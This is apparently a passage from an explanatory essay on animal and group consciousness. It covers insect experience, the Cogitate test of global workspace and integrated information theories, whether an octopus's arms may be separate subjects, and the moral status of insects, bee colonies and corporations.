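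Klein and Barron have a better answer to critics who say we should explain an animal's behaviour without consciousness whenever we can. This advice comes from the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan, who warned against attributing a "higher" mental process to an animal if a "lower" one would explain what it does. They point out that this counts against insect experience only if experience is one of the higher processes, and they think experience is ancient and widespread.

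Klein and Barron also disagree with Allen-Hermanson about people waking from anaesthesia. In a 2012 study that both sides cite, Jaakko Långsjö and colleagues found that activity in deep brain structures accompanied the return of consciousness. Allen-Hermanson notes that Långsjö's team described minimal cortical activity as necessary. Klein and Barron reply that this activity was mainly in the anterior cingulate cortex, and that damage to one side of that region doesn't usually abolish consciousness.

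*Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* draws the opposite conclusion about insects. It argues that the cortex is necessary for experience in humans, and that the computations the cortex performs should guide the search for experience in other animals. The computations it proposes involve a hierarchy of forward models, which predict what will follow from the present state. Both sides therefore compare functions rather than anatomy, and they disagree mainly about which human functions matter.

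The biologist Jon Mallatt and the psychiatrist Todd Feinberg suggest that when the cortex evolved in mammals, it took over work that older structures had done. This could reconcile some of the evidence, because a person might then need a cortex to be conscious even though an insect doesn't. Similarly, a company that has moved its accounts to a computer may be unable to go back to paper.

*The exploration of consciousness in insects* (Chittka, Skeels and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence on insects' emotions, attention, prediction and sleep. It says there is still no formal certainty that insects are conscious, partly because researchers can't agree which functions produce consciousness in humans.

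### Information that many parts of the brain can use

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars introduced in the 1980s, also links consciousness to bringing information together. According to the theory, many specialised processes in the brain work at once without our being aware of them. They compete for access to a shared workspace, and whatever gets in becomes available to the processes for speech, memory, planning and so on. We are conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it in this way. Stanislas Dehaene and others think this broadcast involves a sudden surge of activity, or "ignition", in a network that includes the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain.

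Global workspace theory makes consciousness depend on shared access to information. A hub might provide that access, but the theory doesn't require a single source of commands. The workspace resembles a ship's public-address system more than its chart. If someone announces a fire in the galley, every department can use the information, but the announcement doesn't plot the fire on a map or tell anyone what to do.

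Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which gives broadcasting no special role, identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself as a whole, in ways its separate parts could not. Supporters think the network with the most of this power in humans is probably towards the back of the cortex.

#### The adversarial test

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports a test by the Cogitate Consortium that supporters of both theories helped to design. The consortium set out in advance each theory's predictions and the results that would count against it. Researchers who favoured neither theory collected and analysed the data.

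The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes while watching for particular targets. Each image stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and was easy to see. The researchers measured blood flow in the brains of 120 people and magnetic fields outside the heads of 102 others. They also recorded from electrodes that 34 patients already had in their brains for medical reasons.

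| What the researchers examined | Global workspace prediction | Integrated information prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where brain activity reveals what someone is seeing | The prefrontal cortex carries this information | The back of the cortex carries it best | Both areas revealed the type of image, but only the back reliably revealed which way a face was turned |
| What happens while an image stays on the screen | Brief prefrontal activity when it appears and again when it disappears | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | Some activity at the back lasted, and the prefrontal cortex responded when images appeared but generally not when they disappeared |
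| Which areas become synchronised | Brief links between prefrontal and visual areas | Lasting links within the back of the cortex | The planned measure supported neither theory, and a second measure found brief links of both kinds |

In the patients with electrodes, a computer program could tell faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy using activity at the back of the cortex, and about 70% using prefrontal activity, where guessing would give 50%. Adding the prefrontal signals to those from the back didn't improve the results. Both theories can accept this, because a workspace only has to broadcast information, not add to it.

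The most serious result for global workspace theory was that none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes in the main analysis showed the predicted response when images disappeared. The predictions agreed in advance made no exception for a blank screen, which a supporter could argue wasn't interesting enough to enter the workspace.

Integrated information theory did better on duration, although only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex recorded activity that lasted as long as the image. Information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, even when the face stayed on the screen. The lack of lasting synchronisation is more damaging, because the theory says connections within the network determine what a person experiences.

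Neither failure refutes the theory's central idea. Ferrante and colleagues explain that they tested each theory's predictions about where and when brain activity occurs, so a supporter could revise those details and keep the rest. The participants could also see every image clearly, so the experiment couldn't compare conscious with unconscious perception. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that the consortium declined to give a verdict and that supporters of global workspace theory have published their own interpretation. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test both theories in monkeys and mice.

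### How many subjects are there in an octopus?

An octopus's arms contain most of its neurons and can grip, probe and pull back from harm even when severed. In *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?*, the philosopher Sidney Carls-Diamante considers whether an arm might have its own field of consciousness, in addition to the octopus's.

*Cephalopod Behavior* traces her reasoning to the isomorphism thesis, the idea that the structure of an animal's consciousness follows the structure of its nervous system. If an octopus's nervous system consists of several partly independent networks, its consciousness may be a "community of minds" instead of one unified field. On the most divided version, the brain and each of the eight arms would be separate subjects, nine in all. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has also considered a division into two, one for the brain and one for all the arms, because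 nerves connect the arms to each other without going through the brain.

The isomorphism thesis leaves open which aspects of the nervous system's structure matter. Physical distance alone shouldn't matter, since a single model can be spread over many places. On Merker's theory, an arm would be conscious only if it had a model, sensitive to its needs, of itself in its surroundings. A severed arm that rejects bitter food might do so by local reflex, without such a model. On global workspace theory, the arm would need its own workspace.

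Both theories therefore fit more easily with a single centre of experience in the octopus's brain. Experience there might not include most of what the arms do, much as people don't feel their spinal cords adjusting each muscle when they reach for a cup. But it would probably include some of what they do. *Cephalopod Behavior* describes lobes in the brain that combine signals from throughout the body, and octopuses can learn to guide an arm using information from the arm itself.

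Split-brain patients show that conscious subjects are hard to count, even in a species that can talk. *Modelling developments in consciousness within a multidimensional framework* notes that researchers still disagree about whether these patients have one stream of consciousness or two, and says that any organism with little unity may have more than one. If an octopus's arms have experiences of their own, pinching a severed arm might cause pain that the rest of the animal never feels.

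### What has moral status?

Something has moral status if it matters for its own sake, so that we could wrong it by harming it. The philosopher Peter Singer holds that only beings that can suffer or enjoy things have interests. Kicking a stone down the road doesn't wrong the stone, because nothing we do to it can affect its welfare.

Other philosophers don't require experience for moral standing. Paul Taylor argued in 1986 that every living organism has a good of its own, because its activities are directed towards keeping itself alive and reproducing. Shelly Kagan argued in 2019 that agency might be enough for moral standing even in a being that felt nothing. These views correspond to the two meanings of "goals of its own", since Taylor's depends on an organism's needs and Kagan's on a being's preferences and choices.

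On Singer's view, central control matters to moral status only if experience depends on it. On Taylor's, it doesn't matter, because a plant can flourish without it. It matters most on a view like Kagan's, if Ismael is right that a system needs a central model to set goals and work out how to reach them.

| | Experience, if Merker's theory is right | Goals that come from its own needs | Goals that it represents |
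|---|---|---|---|
| Insect | Probably | Yes | Yes, in at least some species |
| Insect colony | Probably not | Arguably | No good evidence |
| Corporation | Probably not | Doubtful | Yes |

#### Insects

If Klein and Barron are right, insects have experiences, but on Singer's view they have moral status only if those experiences can be pleasant or unpleasant. Merker's model makes it likely that they can, because it includes needs that the animal experiences as feelings. Someone who thinks insects perceive the world but have no feelings would need a different argument for protecting them.

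Uncertainty about whether an animal is conscious may be enough to change how we should treat it. *Phenomenal interface theory* notes that the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness recognised a realistic possibility of conscious experience in insects, octopuses and crabs. The declaration, which scientists and philosophers launched in 2024, adds that ignoring this possibility in decisions that affect an animal would be irresponsible.

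In 2007 the philosopher Peter Carruthers argued that navigating insects such as bees have simple beliefs, desires and plans, whether or not they are conscious. If having a mind of this kind gave an animal moral claims on us, bees would have them too. Carruthers treated this as a challenge for ethical theory because he found it hard to believe that individual insects have such claims, but others might conclude that we should take bees more seriously.

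#### Insect colonies

Honeybees keep their brood warm, store food for the winter and produce new colonies by swarming. Since most workers never reproduce, the colony itself seems to have needs. Suppose a beekeeper could merge one colony into another without harming or distressing any bee. Nobody would have lost anything on Singer's view, but a view like Taylor's, if extended from organisms to colonies, would imply that something with a good of its own had ceased to exist.

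A colony has no shared model that combines its surroundings, its needs and its possible actions, so Merker's theory gives no reason to think it has experiences in addition to those of the bees. However, Daniel Friedman and Eirik Søvik argued in 2019 that colonies meet many of the conditions scientists use to attribute consciousness to humans and individual bees. They proposed using ant colonies to test theories of consciousness. If a theory implies that a colony is conscious, its supporters must either accept this or explain what the theory has left out.

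#### Corporations

If moral status depends on representing goals and choosing between them, a corporation is a better candidate for it than a colony. The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that corporations can be full moral persons because their internal procedures turn the actions of individuals into decisions that belong to the corporation. Those procedures serve many of the same functions as Ismael's hub.

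Whether a corporation has experiences is a separate question. In 2015 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued that if consciousness is purely physical, the United States is probably conscious. Its people exchange huge amounts of information, and it monitors itself and responds to its surroundings, so he challenges us to name a relevant difference between it and a brain. Klein and Barron could reply that they require the functions behind consciousness to be closely tied to biological problems, such as those an animal faces when it starts to move around. A supporter of global workspace theory can't give the same reply so easily, because an organisation can broadcast information to all its departments.

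Christian List gave a different answer in 2018, using integrated information theory. The theory attributes consciousness to a system only if it is more integrated than the systems it overlaps with. The parts of one person's brain influence one another far more than the members of a company do, so the theory implies that the members are conscious and the company isn't. The 2025 results make the theory a less secure basis for List's argument, although the part he relies on wasn't tested.

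List and Pettit had already argued that a group agent's rights should depend on how they affect individuals. On this view, a law may protect a company's property because this benefits its employees, customers or owners, but the company has no claim of its own. If closing the company would leave all of those people no worse off, we would have no reason to keep it open for its own sake.

This doesn't excuse the company from responsibility. A company that can understand the evidence about a dangerous product and decide to withdraw it may deserve blame for continuing to sell it, even if nothing we do could make the company suffer.
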